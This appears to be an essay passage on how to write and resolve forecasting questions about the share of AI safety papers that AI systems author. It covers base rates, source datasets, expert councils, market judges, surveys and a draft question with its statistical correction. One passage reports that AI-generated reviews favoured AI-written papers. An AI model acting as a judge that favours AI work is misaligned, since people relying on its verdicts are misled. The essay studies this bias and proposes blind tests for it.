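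The difficulty is that safety papers are a small part of AI research, so even a low error rate produces a lot of false matches. Take 50,000 AI papers, of which 1,000 are about safety. A classifier that recognises 90% of the safety papers and wrongly accepts 2% of the others will flag

900 + 980 = 1,880 papers.

That's almost twice the true number, and more than half of the papers on the list don't belong there. Anyone who knows both rates can work back to the right total with the same formula that recovers P(E) from P(Y):

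true share = (share flagged − false acceptance rate) / (recognition rate − false acceptance rate) = (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 2%.

The correction depends heavily on the false acceptance rate. If the real rate is 1.5% but the resolver believes it's 2%, the classifier flags 1,635 papers and the correction gives about 720, which is 28% too low. To measure the rate well enough, people would have to check many rejected and accepted papers by hand. They would also have to agree on what safety research is, so the resolver would still need a panel to judge a few hundred papers, and would use the classifier to extend those judgements to all of them.

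A resolver today would probably give a language model each paper's title and abstract, along with a written definition of safety research. A definition in ordinary language works better than a list of words when papers use new vocabulary. As with Pangram, the criteria should specify the model version, and they should include the exact instructions. The resolver should publish the model's reason for each decision so that traders can check it.

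### Datasets that could serve as the total

Several groups have already built lists or counts of safety research. The table shows what each one covers and how current it is.

| Source | What it covers | How papers get in | Latest update | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum, arXiv and other media | Collected by researchers, with a classifier for further arXiv papers | 2022 | Yes |
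| Riedel and Deibel | Research on transformative AI safety | Judged on motive and substance | 2020 | Some |
| StampyAI | Papers, blogs, forum posts and videos | Chosen by volunteers | Late 2023, as of August 2024 | Selected posts |
| ETO | English-language research articles | Classifier | December 2024 | No |
| *Shallow Review* | Technical safety work, sorted by research agenda | Chosen by its editors | Yearly | Some |

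The collections by Kirchner and colleagues and by Riedel and Deibel stop years before 2027, so they can't resolve a question about that year. Kirchner and colleagues' work is still useful as an example of what can go wrong. Their summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, reports a surprising drop in arXiv papers in recent years. The drop turned out to be an error, which they corrected in the published data. Resolving a forecasting question with the first version would have recorded a decline in alignment research that never happened.

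StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, maintained by volunteers, is the successor to that collection. It adds selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, individual blogs, and YouTube playlists and channels. StampyAI lists the size on its download page as between 10,000 and 100,000 entries. In an archived copy of that page from August 2024, the newest data files were nine months old. Unless the volunteers have resumed regular updates, the dataset can't supply a total for any recent year.

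It also includes items that aren't papers, and counts a video or a two-page blog post as one entry, the same as a long technical report. Each entry has an identifier, source, title, authors, text, URL and date, but the standard fields don't link two versions of the same work. If a researcher posts a summary on LessWrong and the full paper on arXiv, someone has to match the titles by hand to avoid counting the work twice. Kirchner and colleagues reduced this problem in their analysis by using only the Alignment Forum and arXiv, which they described as their two largest non-redundant sources.

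Leaving out forum posts would avoid the matching, but according to *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the researchers who answered a 2022 survey considered the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. The proportion may be much lower today, because the survey is four years old and the field has since grown a great deal at conferences.

*AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, estimates that researchers published 31,270 English-language articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, about 2% of all AI articles, and that yearly output grew by 313% over the period. If growth was steady, that implies roughly 7,100 articles in 2021. Metaculus' arXiv question for almost the same year resolved at 560, less than a twelfth as many.

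Some of the difference must come from journal and conference papers that never appear on arXiv, and some from a broader idea of safety. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the largest producers are big universities such as Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, along with Chinese organisations. Google moves to the top only when ETO counts highly cited articles. This ranking seems to reflect academic computer science as a whole, and someone mainly interested in alignment might find most of the 31,270 articles irrelevant.

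Estimates of all AI research vary just as widely. ETO's 2% implies about 1.6 million AI articles in six years, or 260,000 a year. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites 22,822 English-language AI publications and patents for 2021, less than a tenth as many. If a question writer takes the safety total from one source and the AI total from another, the choice of AI total alone could change the percentage more than tenfold.

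The yearly *Shallow Review* of technical AI safety takes the opposite approach and sorts work by research agenda. Its page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers on sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can recognise. It also lists 12 on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training data; 9 on model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training; and 3 on causal abstractions.

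The editors don't publish an overall total, and a resolver who added up the papers under each agenda would have to check for duplicates. The review is more useful for a narrower question, such as how many of the 44 papers it lists under sparse coding are AI-authored. Someone could read them all in a few weeks. But editors who know that traders are betting on their list could come under pressure about what to include, and they might also exclude AI-written papers as a matter of policy.

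AI can now build such a list quickly. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that a newcomer to the field built with Claude in 2026. It was meant to condense each paper so that an AI with a specific problem could decide which ones to read. But the database was incomplete. Commenters pointed to two websites of interpretability research, and the author found that the database lacked two papers from one site and had nothing from the other.

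One of those commenters had worked on the team behind the first site but had still overlooked the arXiv copies of its papers, because those copies had almost no citations. Readers presumably cite the web versions. A list that excluded arXiv papers with few citations would therefore miss some influential work and nearly every paper from the past month, including the AI-authored ones. The same commenter also valued the team's short monthly updates, which raises the question of whether an informal web page with a few results counts as a paper.

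### Sixty papers and five totals

If a resolver finds 60 AI-authored safety papers from one year, their share depends almost entirely on the total the resolver divides by.

| Total | Papers | 60 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus' arXiv count, January 2021 to January 2022 | 560 | 10.7% |
| Level for 2026 implied by Metaculus' six-year forecast | About 2,200 | 2.7% |
| ETO for 2022, assuming steady growth | About 9,400 | 0.6% |
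| ETO for 2017 to 2022 | 31,270 | 0.2% |
| StampyAI's whole dataset | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.06% to 0.6% |

The largest share is more than 50 times the ETO share for 2017 to 2022, even though nobody has disagreed about which papers an AI wrote. A question asking whether AI would write at least 5% of safety papers would resolve Yes using the first total and No using any of the others.

The first row is wrong because it divides new papers by an old total, an error that gets larger every year as the field grows. The last two rows divide one year's papers by several years' output, which makes the share too small. Both errors are easy to spot in a table with dates, but a question that says only "as a share of the dataset" allows them. Only the second row comes close to matching the total to the year of the papers, and it relies on a forecast that closed in February 2025.

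Even with the right year, the 60 papers have to come from the same sources as the total. Perhaps 25 are arXiv preprints, 20 are forum posts and 15 are reports on company websites. Dividing all 60 by an arXiv count of 2,200 gives 2.7%, but only the 25 preprints could be in that count, so the correct arXiv share is 1.1%. To use all 60, the resolver would need a total that also included everyone else's forum posts and company reports, with duplicates removed.

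A count of 60 isn't large compared with what individual people produce. Kirchner and colleagues found six researchers who each had more than 60 articles on the Alignment Forum or arXiv. Many of those were presumably short posts, so a fair comparison would need to account for length or quality. Still, the finding suggests that if the total includes forum posts, one enthusiastic person with a few agents could noticeably change the AI-authored share.

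Each AI-authored paper also adds to the total used to calculate the AI share. If people write 2,140 papers and agents write 60, the share is 60 / 2,200, or 2.7%. If agents also write 2,140, the share is 50%, even though their output has grown almost 36-fold. To reach 90% while people still write 2,140, agents would need to write 19,260. If AI output grew tenfold every year, the share would therefore rise quickly at first and then level off, and a count would show the later growth much more clearly. It's worth asking for both the share and the count, since the resolver needs the count to calculate the share.

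### Shares with a named source

Several of the LEAP expert panel's questions can serve as a model for the wording, since they ask for a percentage that a named source will measure. One is about the share of scientific publications that involve AI. That share will be far higher than the share AI wrote, because it includes papers by astronomers who use neural networks to sort galaxies and psychologists who study how people talk to chatbots. A question about safety papers can take the same form, with a defined set of publications and a stated test for which of them count.

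Even when a question names its source, the answer can change if the source is revised. For a question on working hours assisted by generative AI, Murphy and colleagues showed the panel a starting level of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the team adopted the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert had forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the first figure but only a little more than four times the second. Some experts might have answered differently if they had seen the 4.1% figure.

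Another LEAP question uses a date to limit what counts as "AI", since the term covers both old and new methods. It asks what percentage of sales revenue from recently approved drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. The date prevents a company from counting a drug merely because its chemists used statistical software in 2015. A safety question could likewise count only work by systems released after a stated date, though few older systems could have written a paper anyway.

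LEAP also has a question on private investment in AI "as reported by" the website Our World in Data. That source doesn't fully disclose its method and probably leaves out a good deal, including publicly traded companies' spending on their own research. Forecasters can still predict the published number, and the wording makes clear that this is what they are predicting. A question on "the share of safety papers that are AI-authored, according to the 2027 edition of a named list" would be just as clear, even if the list were incomplete.

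The greater danger for a safety question is that its source stops publishing. Volunteers move on, as they may have done at StampyAI, and ETO's published totals ended with 2022 even though it updated its data in December 2024. Question writers who rely on either should name a second source and specify when the resolver will switch to it, for example if the first has no figures for the year by the following June. The two sources' figures may differ by a factor of ten, so the threshold has to change too. A threshold of 3% for the share on an arXiv count, for instance, might become 0.5% if the question resolves using ETO.

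## Letting experts or named judges decide

Even a perfect count of AI-authored safety papers wouldn't show whether any of them contained a good idea. In 2023, Arb Research, the consultancy behind the proposed relevance panel for alignment papers, drew up a long list of AI questions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One was whether an AI will have invented "at least one promising alignment idea" by 2030, by 2035 or by 2040.

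Arb gave the question three stars, its highest rating, but marked it as not resolvable with reasonable effort. It therefore left the outcome to a resolution council, a group of experts who decide questions that no public source can settle. A high-quality survey of alignment researchers could decide it instead, if one exists by then.

### What counts as a promising idea

The question avoids most of the problems with counting papers. The idea can appear in a conference paper, a forum post or a company report, no denominator is needed, and weak papers don't make a Yes more likely, however many there are. But the resolution now depends on what counts as "promising" and "invented".

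In Anthropic's two projects, Claude agents devised methods that beat the human baselines. A generous council could already answer Yes for all three dates on that evidence, but a strict one could object that humans chose the problems, that most of the later project's methods were close variations on one another, and that the idea Anthropic tried on its production systems brought no significant gain. If the generous council is right, Arb set the threshold too low, and the questions about 2035 and 2040 add no information.

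The criteria also don't specify when the council should judge the idea. A method from 2029 could look promising in January 2030 and turn out to be useless by 2032. A Yes for 2030 should probably stand because the method was promising at the time, but a council that met late might disagree.

The survey option needs a threshold. If 40% of alignment researchers say that an AI has invented a promising idea, it's unclear from the wording whether the question resolves Yes. Someone also has to decide whether the survey is "high-quality" and what happens if its result contradicts the council's decision.

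Another, better-designed question on Arb's list asks how many papers by Chinese organisations Western alignment researchers would rate 9 or 10 out of 10 if they didn't know who had done the research. The same method would work for AI. An organiser could mix ideas from AI systems with ideas from people, have one editor rewrite them all in the same style, and ask researchers to rate them. If 3 in 100 human ideas and 2 in 100 AI ideas scored 9 or 10, forecasters would learn far more than from a bare Yes. Raters might still recognise famous ideas, so the organiser would have to use fairly obscure ones.

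### The 2019 council and Metaculus' version

The term comes from the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, which the 2019 project behind the database of AI questions launched as an experiment. The council's founders wanted to ask about things that might never happen in public. Their example was a forecast from 2000 that by 2020 an AI would learn to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level by playing only against itself. The technology very plausibly existed by 2020, but nobody had bothered to build the player, so the forecast was wrong on a strict reading. A council could instead decide whether someone could have built it.

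The founders also wanted the council to compare results on different benchmarks, settle definitions, and judge how plausible a research programme looked. Resolving Arb's question requires the last two.

The organisers planned to start with a panel of at least five members from different organisations and technical fields, each with at least a doctoral student's background in AI. The members would meet about once a quarter, spend around three hours on each batch of questions plus some overhead, and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. They would publicly pledge to vote by a set date but wouldn't have to give reasons. The organisers would add each verdict to a public record to guide later cases.

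If the council in Arb's question voted No for 2030 without giving reasons, forecasters thinking about 2035 would not know whether the members found the AI's ideas weak or thought humans had contributed too much to them. The difference would matter because AI progress might fix the first problem without changing the second.

A majority vote also changes the probability a forecaster should give. If each of five members has a 70% chance of voting Yes and they decide independently, the chance of a Yes majority is 84%. If they always agree, it stays at 70%. Alignment researchers read the same papers and often know each other, so the right figure is probably in between.

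Metaculus uses councils to make ambiguous resolutions less likely, but only for questions it thinks could be among the 1% with the most impact. A council has the final say, but its job is to find the outcome that best fits the question and its written criteria, so it has less freedom than a judge who simply gives an opinion.

Metaculus may replace a member who isn't available, which matters a lot for a question about 2040. If each of five members has a 5% chance of dropping out in any year, the chance that all five remain after 14 years is about 3%. Most forecasters would then be predicting the votes of people nobody has chosen yet.

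Councils are an exception to Metaculus' usual approach. The site's *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask for criteria that leave little room for discretion, forbid authors from giving themselves or other users authority over the outcome, and reject most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. They also recommend a "clairvoyance test", which they associate with the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who saw the future could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. "Will an AI invent a promising alignment idea?" fails because it doesn't define "promising". A council makes the question answerable by replacing it with one that passes the test, such as "Will most of these five people vote Yes on 1 March 2030?"

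### Asking Richard Ngo

The AI researcher Richard Ngo was to judge the outcome of the Manifold market *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*. He had predicted that AI would do better than most peer reviewers. Jacob Pfau, a doctoral student who also worked on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, created the market and promised to ask Ngo in January 2026 whether the prediction had come true.

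Pfau would ask Ngo to compare AI with the median reviewer at a recent ICLR conference on two abilities: writing reviews that people prefer when they don't know who wrote them, and spotting important errors. If Ngo thought AI was better at only one of these, the market would resolve to 50%. If Ngo didn't answer, it would resolve to Pfau's own probability.

One trader, a Manifold moderator who was not commenting in that role, thought this arrangement could mislead newcomers. Another user had posted a preprint about AI reviewing and suggested it might already justify a Yes. Pfau called the preprint strong evidence but said he would wait for results on both abilities. The trader found it egregious to suggest that the preprint came close to justifying even 50%, and noted that Pfau had just become the second-largest holder of Yes shares in a highly subjective market.

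Pfau replied that Ngo would decide if at all possible, and that he himself didn't bet on his own markets when the outcome depended on his judgement. If Ngo stayed silent and the price was between 20% and 80%, Pfau would sell his shares before resolving the market. He also edited his comment on the preprint to say it was only a personal view.

Under that promise, Pfau could still keep his Yes shares at a price of 85% and then choose the percentage that determined their value. There is no sign that he planned to, but a promise not to trade at all would have removed the worry. He made that promise in Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, which could also resolve to his own probability.

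The same trader disagreed with Pfau about what it means to outperform a reviewer. Most papers have no egregious technical flaw, so an AI could match human reviewers on nearly all of them and still miss the few flaws that matter most. The trader compared this to an airport scanner that always reports "no bomb", which is right almost every time and useless. Pfau answered that Ngo's prediction was about ordinary reviewers on ordinary papers. He remembered an earlier post in which Ngo had suggested two tests, one that fit Pfau's reading and one that fit the trader's. Pfau proposed resolving to 50% if the tests gave different results, and later moved details from the comments into the criteria so that new traders would see them.

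At one point before the market resolved, its price implied a 73% chance of Yes. Web searches found no record of Ngo's answer or of how the market resolved.

One clear advantage of asking Ngo was that traders could read what he had written and work out what he was likely to say. But he would have been judging his own prediction, which would have given him some reason to lean towards Yes. Daniel Litt had the opposite incentive when he judged his bet about AI-written mathematics papers, because a Yes would cost him money, and this made his concession more convincing.

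Naming two judges who disagree is another way to deal with bias. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on a disagreement between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put the chance above 16%, and Paul Christiano, who put it below 8%. It would resolve Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

Requiring acknowledgment from either of two judges can give very different results from requiring it from both. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of acknowledging a real success and a 5% chance of acknowledging a false one, and they decide independently. If either is enough, the question resolves Yes for 96% of real successes and about 10% of false ones. If both must agree, it resolves Yes for 64% and 0.25%. Accepting either judge is reasonable for a mathematics contest with official marks, where false successes are rare. Requiring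 both is probably safer for a promising alignment idea, since people are likely to make many weak claims.

### The dispute over the LEAP survey

Arb's alternative to a council was a survey of researchers, but people can easily misread forecasts about a survey, as LEAP's experience shows. LEAP panelists forecast what share of the panel would choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's report presented their average answers as probabilities.

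Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected at first to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and respondents could not choose "none of these". Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. He agreed that the report should have said "best matching", since respondents were choosing the closest scenario, not endorsing every detail.

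The next, more basic objection was that an expert's answer is a predicted share of votes and doesn't reveal how confident the expert is. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should an expert who is 99% sure of it. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

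Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree by then on whether it has, so experts' answers to this question would not be probabilities. An expert who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, and one who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%.

Murphy, speaking for himself and not for the institute, defended reporting the answers as probabilities. The survey used intersubjective resolution, in which the group's later opinion stands in for a fact that nobody can check. This lets the organisers reward accurate answers, and it relies on the fact that a crowd's combined judgement tends to be better than most individuals'. He admitted that the report hadn't made this clear. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the wording to say that the average expert "thinks that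 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress has been closest to the rapid scenario.

The correction was right, but the volcano example assumes that experts report the share they consider most likely. An expert who instead averages over the possible outcomes would answer 51% for a 51% chance of eruption. The LEAP question didn't specify which kind of answer to give, so experts may have given different kinds.

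A survey about AI's alignment ideas would have the same problem. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will have a clear success by 2030. 80% of researchers will say that AI has invented a promising idea if it does, and 20% if it doesn't.

| What the question asks for | The expert's answer |
|---|---|
| The most likely share of researchers who say yes | 80% |
| The average share over both possibilities | 56% |
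| The chance that more than half say yes | 60% |

All three answers follow from the same beliefs. The last suits a forecasting question best because it is clearly a probability and the survey result will resolve it. It matches the chance of a clear success here only because most of the researchers would always be right.

### When judgement helps

Judges are most useful when an event fits the wording of a question but not its purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be "out of power". The criteria included being prevented from fulfilling his duties, which, read literally, might cover half an hour in a broken lift if he missed an important meeting. A sensible judge would ignore that, or a chatbot added to a byline as a joke. According to Astral Codex Ten, with thousands of markets resolving each month, at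 least one can be expected to depend on a case like this.

Metaculus follows the written text of a question to be fair to forecasters. If two people read the criteria carefully and reasonably interpret them differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast will also be less useful because it mixes answers to two different questions. A judge who follows the spirit of the question can make this worse, since forecasters may disagree about the spirit too.

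An invented example shows when a council is worth having. Suppose people initially think there is a 30% chance of E, the event that AI has made a real contribution to alignment. A council of unknown strictness is equally likely to be lenient or strict. A lenient council has a 100% chance of answering Yes if E has happened and a 60% chance if it hasn't. For a strict council, those chances are 60% and 6%.

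| Who decides | Chance of Yes if E | Chance of Yes if not E | Chance of E after a Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| A council with known standards | 85% | 10% | 78% |
| A council of unknown strictness | 80% | 33% | 51% |

The council with known standards is much better than the rule, while the other council is slightly worse, even though its members are experts and the rule is crude. Forecasters and readers of the result need to know how strict the judges are. Before the question opens, organisers could have the judges decide five or ten past cases and publish the votes with reasons. Carl's paper on refusals and the agents' best weak-to-strong method would be good cases to include. The organisers of Manifold's market on autonomous AI research, which three judges will decide, could easily have done this with 20 papers from an earlier month.

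### How often questions go wrong

Pfau guessed that 33% of questions about AI on Metaculus and 66% on Manifold are badly specified, counting a question if its ambiguity shifted his own probability by more than ten percentage points. For Polymarket, he guessed that fewer than 5% of markets across all topics were contentious. These are one experienced user's impressions from about 2024, and he didn't publish a count.

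His typical example is a question about an AI benchmark that doesn't specify whether the model may search the web, or make several attempts and submit its most common answer. He thought halving the rate of ambiguity would be quite easy, but getting it down to 5% would be hard. He suggested that Manifold add a feed of well-defined questions, which users could select by voting, or a badge for creators who had dealt with every request for clarification. He wanted Metaculus to have a moderator who knew the usual ambiguities in AI benchmarks.

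*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions. This figure covers all topics, so it can't be compared directly with Pfau's 33%. But ambiguous questions often resolve without trouble because the outcome doesn't depend on the unclear wording. "Will an AI write a safety paper?" is very vague, but everyone would have agreed on the answer in 2015. Vague wording probably does more harm now that AI does part of the work on many papers.

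### 1,499 questions without a human judge

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch had language models both write and resolve the questions. Agents with web access read news articles and company forecasts and proposed 14,073 questions. Other agents checked these for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could find the answer. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, all due to resolve between October and December 2025.

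Three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro then looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cast a further vote on those. A human forecaster checked a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and the agents had answered two other questions that they should have annulled.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
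|---|---|---|
| Questions that the agents resolved wrongly | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| Questions that needed annulment | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |

The estimates are slightly higher than the raw counts of four and three in 100 because Bosse and colleagues allowed for the small sample. They conclude that their questions compare favourably with those on Metaculus, and they may be right, but the interval for annulments includes the 8% figure for Metaculus. Outside forecasters whom they asked to rate a separate sample rejected about 8% of the questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

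The agents annulled far too few questions, only five of the 1,499, while the human's sample suggests that about 58 needed it. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. They tended to rely on snippets in search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. For a question about American road safety grants, the Gemini agent answered after finding a recent "last updated" date on the current website. Claude either concluded that it couldn't verify the answer or, with a different prompt, found archived copies of the page from the right period.

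The agents also had trouble with databases that require filling in a form, with long PDF documents, and with showing that something obscure had not happened. A question about AI-authored safety research can involve all three. To resolve it as No, an agent might have to search a conference's submission system, read hundreds of papers and establish that nobody had disclosed AI authorship in an appendix. The questions in the study were mostly about policy, markets, courts and diplomacy, where newspapers report most of the important events. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still depend on AI authorship being disclosed publicly.

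Agents could still do most of the searching and leave people to decide the questions on which the agents disagree. The human checker needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI help. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, while checking only the 131 disputed ones would take about 28. People should also check a random sample of the questions on which the agents agreed, because copies of the same model can make the same mistake.

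Letting a language model decide whether an AI's alignment idea is promising would be riskier. At the interpretability workshop, AI-generated reviews of heavily AI-written papers were more favourable than human reviews. A model that resolved Arb's question might also rate AI ideas more favourably than people would. An organiser could test for this by having the model and a group of researchers rate the same mix of human and AI ideas without authors' names. The organiser would then use the model only if it didn't favour the AI ideas more than the researchers did.

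## A draft question and how it would resolve

The example question below fills in all six blanks, mostly with rules that would have prevented a problem in one of the real cases. A version for actual use would also name the judges and include an annex with the technical settings.

### The criteria

**What percentage of alignment papers first posted in 2027 will be AI-authored?**

1. Forecasting runs from 1 January to 31 March 2027. The answer is the panel's published estimate, to one decimal place, even if later evidence points to a different share.
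2. A paper is eligible if it is in English, reports at least one new result and the method behind it, and first appeared in 2027 on arXiv, the Alignment Forum or a company research site listed in the annex. For arXiv, the date is the submission date of version 1. Review articles and position papers do not count.
3. A paper is about alignment if its findings bear on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, or how to detect when they don't. The authors' motives don't matter. A language model screens titles and abstracts using the version and instructions in the annex. Two judges then confirm the topic of each paper drawn for the sample.
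4. On 31 January 2028 the organisers save every paper that passes the screen and publish the list. They shuffle it, using the next draw of a named public lottery as the random seed. The sample is the first 400 papers that qualify.
5. Versions of the same work belong to one project. So do papers that test the same idea by the same method and differ only in the model, dataset or setting. Only a project's earliest paper can enter the sample.
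6. Judges score the question, design, execution, analysis and writing from 0 (people did it) to 3 (AI did it, and people supplied at most resources, technical repairs or approval). A paper is AI-authored if design, execution and analysis all score 3. The other two stages can have any score, and the byline has no effect.
7. The organisers send the authors of every sampled paper a form about the five stages and allow 60 days for a reply. Judges rely first on work logs, then on the disclosure statement, then on the reply. If these conflict, the earlier one in that order decides, but authors can always admit to more AI use than they disclosed. A detector score of 50% or more only obliges the judges to ask for logs or dated drafts. A paper is not AI-authored unless the evidence shows that it passes the test in clause 6.
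8. The judges are A, B and C, with D and E as substitutes. Two of them score each paper separately, and a third decides if they disagree. Judges may not trade on the question or score papers by their own colleagues.
9. The organisers mix at least 200 test papers into the sample. They hold complete logs for these papers but don't show them to the judges. They use the results to correct the observed share for the judges' errors. If the corrected share is below zero, the answer is 0%.
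10. The organisers also save the list every month. If a source is unavailable on 31 January 2028, they use the latest copy. The resolver annuls the question if the copies cover less than ten months of arXiv, or if the judges haven't finished by 30 September 2028.

### What the clauses prevent

According to Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, the site assumes that a question is about the "true answer" unless its author stresses otherwise. Nobody will ever know the true share of AI-authored papers, so clause 1 makes clear that forecasters are predicting an estimate. The March closing date avoids the problem with Kalshi's market, which opened when nearly all the relevant papers were already in the conferences' databases.

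Clause 2 lists the venues so that company reports and forum posts can count. Requiring a result excludes documents like the 1,601 mini-papers. The date rule is necessary because arXiv numbers a paper by the month it is announced, which can be later than the month it was submitted, as its help page *Availability of submissions* explains. A paper submitted on 31 December 2027 could therefore have a January 2028 number. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now requires proof of acceptance elsewhere before it takes review articles and position papers, so counting them would partly measure how fast journals and conferences process papers.

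Clause 3 uses a written definition of alignment to avoid the drift of a fixed keyword search. Ignoring motives keeps a paper from getting onto the list just because it includes a paragraph about catastrophic risk.

Saving the list matters because arXiv's records change. Contaldi (2026) found that totals from arXiv's search interface differed from its published totals by about 2%, because papers had been withdrawn or reclassified. Resolvers who built the list in different months would get slightly different lists, and so quite different random samples. The lottery draw stops the organisers from trying several samples and keeping one they like.

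The project rule in clause 5 covers cases like Zochi's two versions. Each project has only one earliest paper, so it has the same chance of entering the sample whether it produced one paper or ten.

The cut-off in clause 6 makes a large difference to how many papers count as AI-authored. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe a 2025 conference for AI-led research where authors reported AI's share of the work at four stages. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, and at least half at every stage in 56.7%. The form in clause 7 could copy this reporting format, though authors at that conference had a reason to overstate AI's role, and many authors elsewhere have a reason to understate it.

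Clause 6 sets no minimum for how much of the text an agent must write, because a minimum would let authors take a paper out of the count by rewriting the agent's draft in their own words.

The order of evidence follows a similar ranking in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). In that ranking, signs of AI style support conclusions only about whole populations of papers, and disclosures measure only the AI use that authors choose to report. Disclosure statements are a weak basis for judging a single paper. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Of those statements, 96.5% mentioned editing and only 16.1% mentioned code. An identical statement that no AI had been involved in the ideas or the experimental design appeared in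 95 unrelated submissions. Sending the form to everyone at least gets an answer about the particular paper.

An admission of more AI use counts even if it appears in a lower-ranked source, because a strict ranking would exclude it. At SODA, for example, authors admitted in a reply to reviewers that AI had generated their whole submission, and replies rank below the disclosure statement.

If a question names its judges in advance, nobody has to look for them after a disagreement. Gil gives the example of a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell dishes made of cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and the two sides had to find an arbiter.

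The monthly copies protect against a source that closes or breaks. Papers With Code, a site that tracked machine-learning papers and results, shut down in July 2025, although its data survive, according to Coursera. arXiv is unlikely to close, but Maltzan (2026), in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, warned that heavy use was straining its search interface and that arXiv planned to replace the interface. In a template about American unemployment claims, Metaculus instead names a newspaper as the backup for official figures, which works because many outlets report that number. No second source covers the same alignment papers, so an old copy of the original list is a safer backup than another source's current list.

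### From 48 papers to an estimate

Suppose the judges class 48 of the 400 papers as AI-authored, which is 12%. A different random sample would have given a slightly different number. The 95% sampling margin is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points, which gives a range of 8.8% to 15.2%.

That margin covers only the luck of the draw, but the judges also make mistakes. Two rates describe how often. Sensitivity is the share of truly AI-authored papers that the judges class as AI-authored. Specificity is the share of all other papers that they correctly class as not AI-authored. The correction for an imperfect classifier of safety papers works here too:

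true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give the derivation in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimate is

(0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.88 ≈ 11.4%.

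As a check, if about 45 of the 400 papers are really AI-authored, the judges recognise 41 of them and wrongly add 7 of the other 355, for a total of 48. With these error rates, the raw count is too high when the true share is below about 17% and too low when it is above that.

Dividing by 0.88 also widens the margin from 3.2 points to 3.6, so the range is roughly 8% to 15%. Less reliable judges would widen it much further. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If the judges correctly classified only half of AI-authored papers and 90% of the others, the denominator would be 0.40 and the margin 8 points.

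The 3.6 points assume that the organisers know the two error rates exactly, but they can only estimate them from the test papers. Edwards and colleagues give a variance that includes this uncertainty:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *a*(1 − *a*)*t*²/*m* + *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *t*)²/*r*] / (*a* + *b* − 1)².

In this formula, *p* is the observed share, *t* the corrected share, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. The sample has *n* papers, and the test set has *m* AI-authored papers and *r* human-led ones. With 100 test papers of each kind, the margin grows to 4.6 points and the range widens to about 7% to 16%. Nearly all of the increase comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because almost nine in ten papers are not AI-authored. Tripling the number of human-led test papers to 300 would cut the margin to 4.0 points, but adding more AI-authored ones would barely change it.

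Edwards and colleagues' example shows that a small test set can make a corrected estimate very imprecise. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the data on the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

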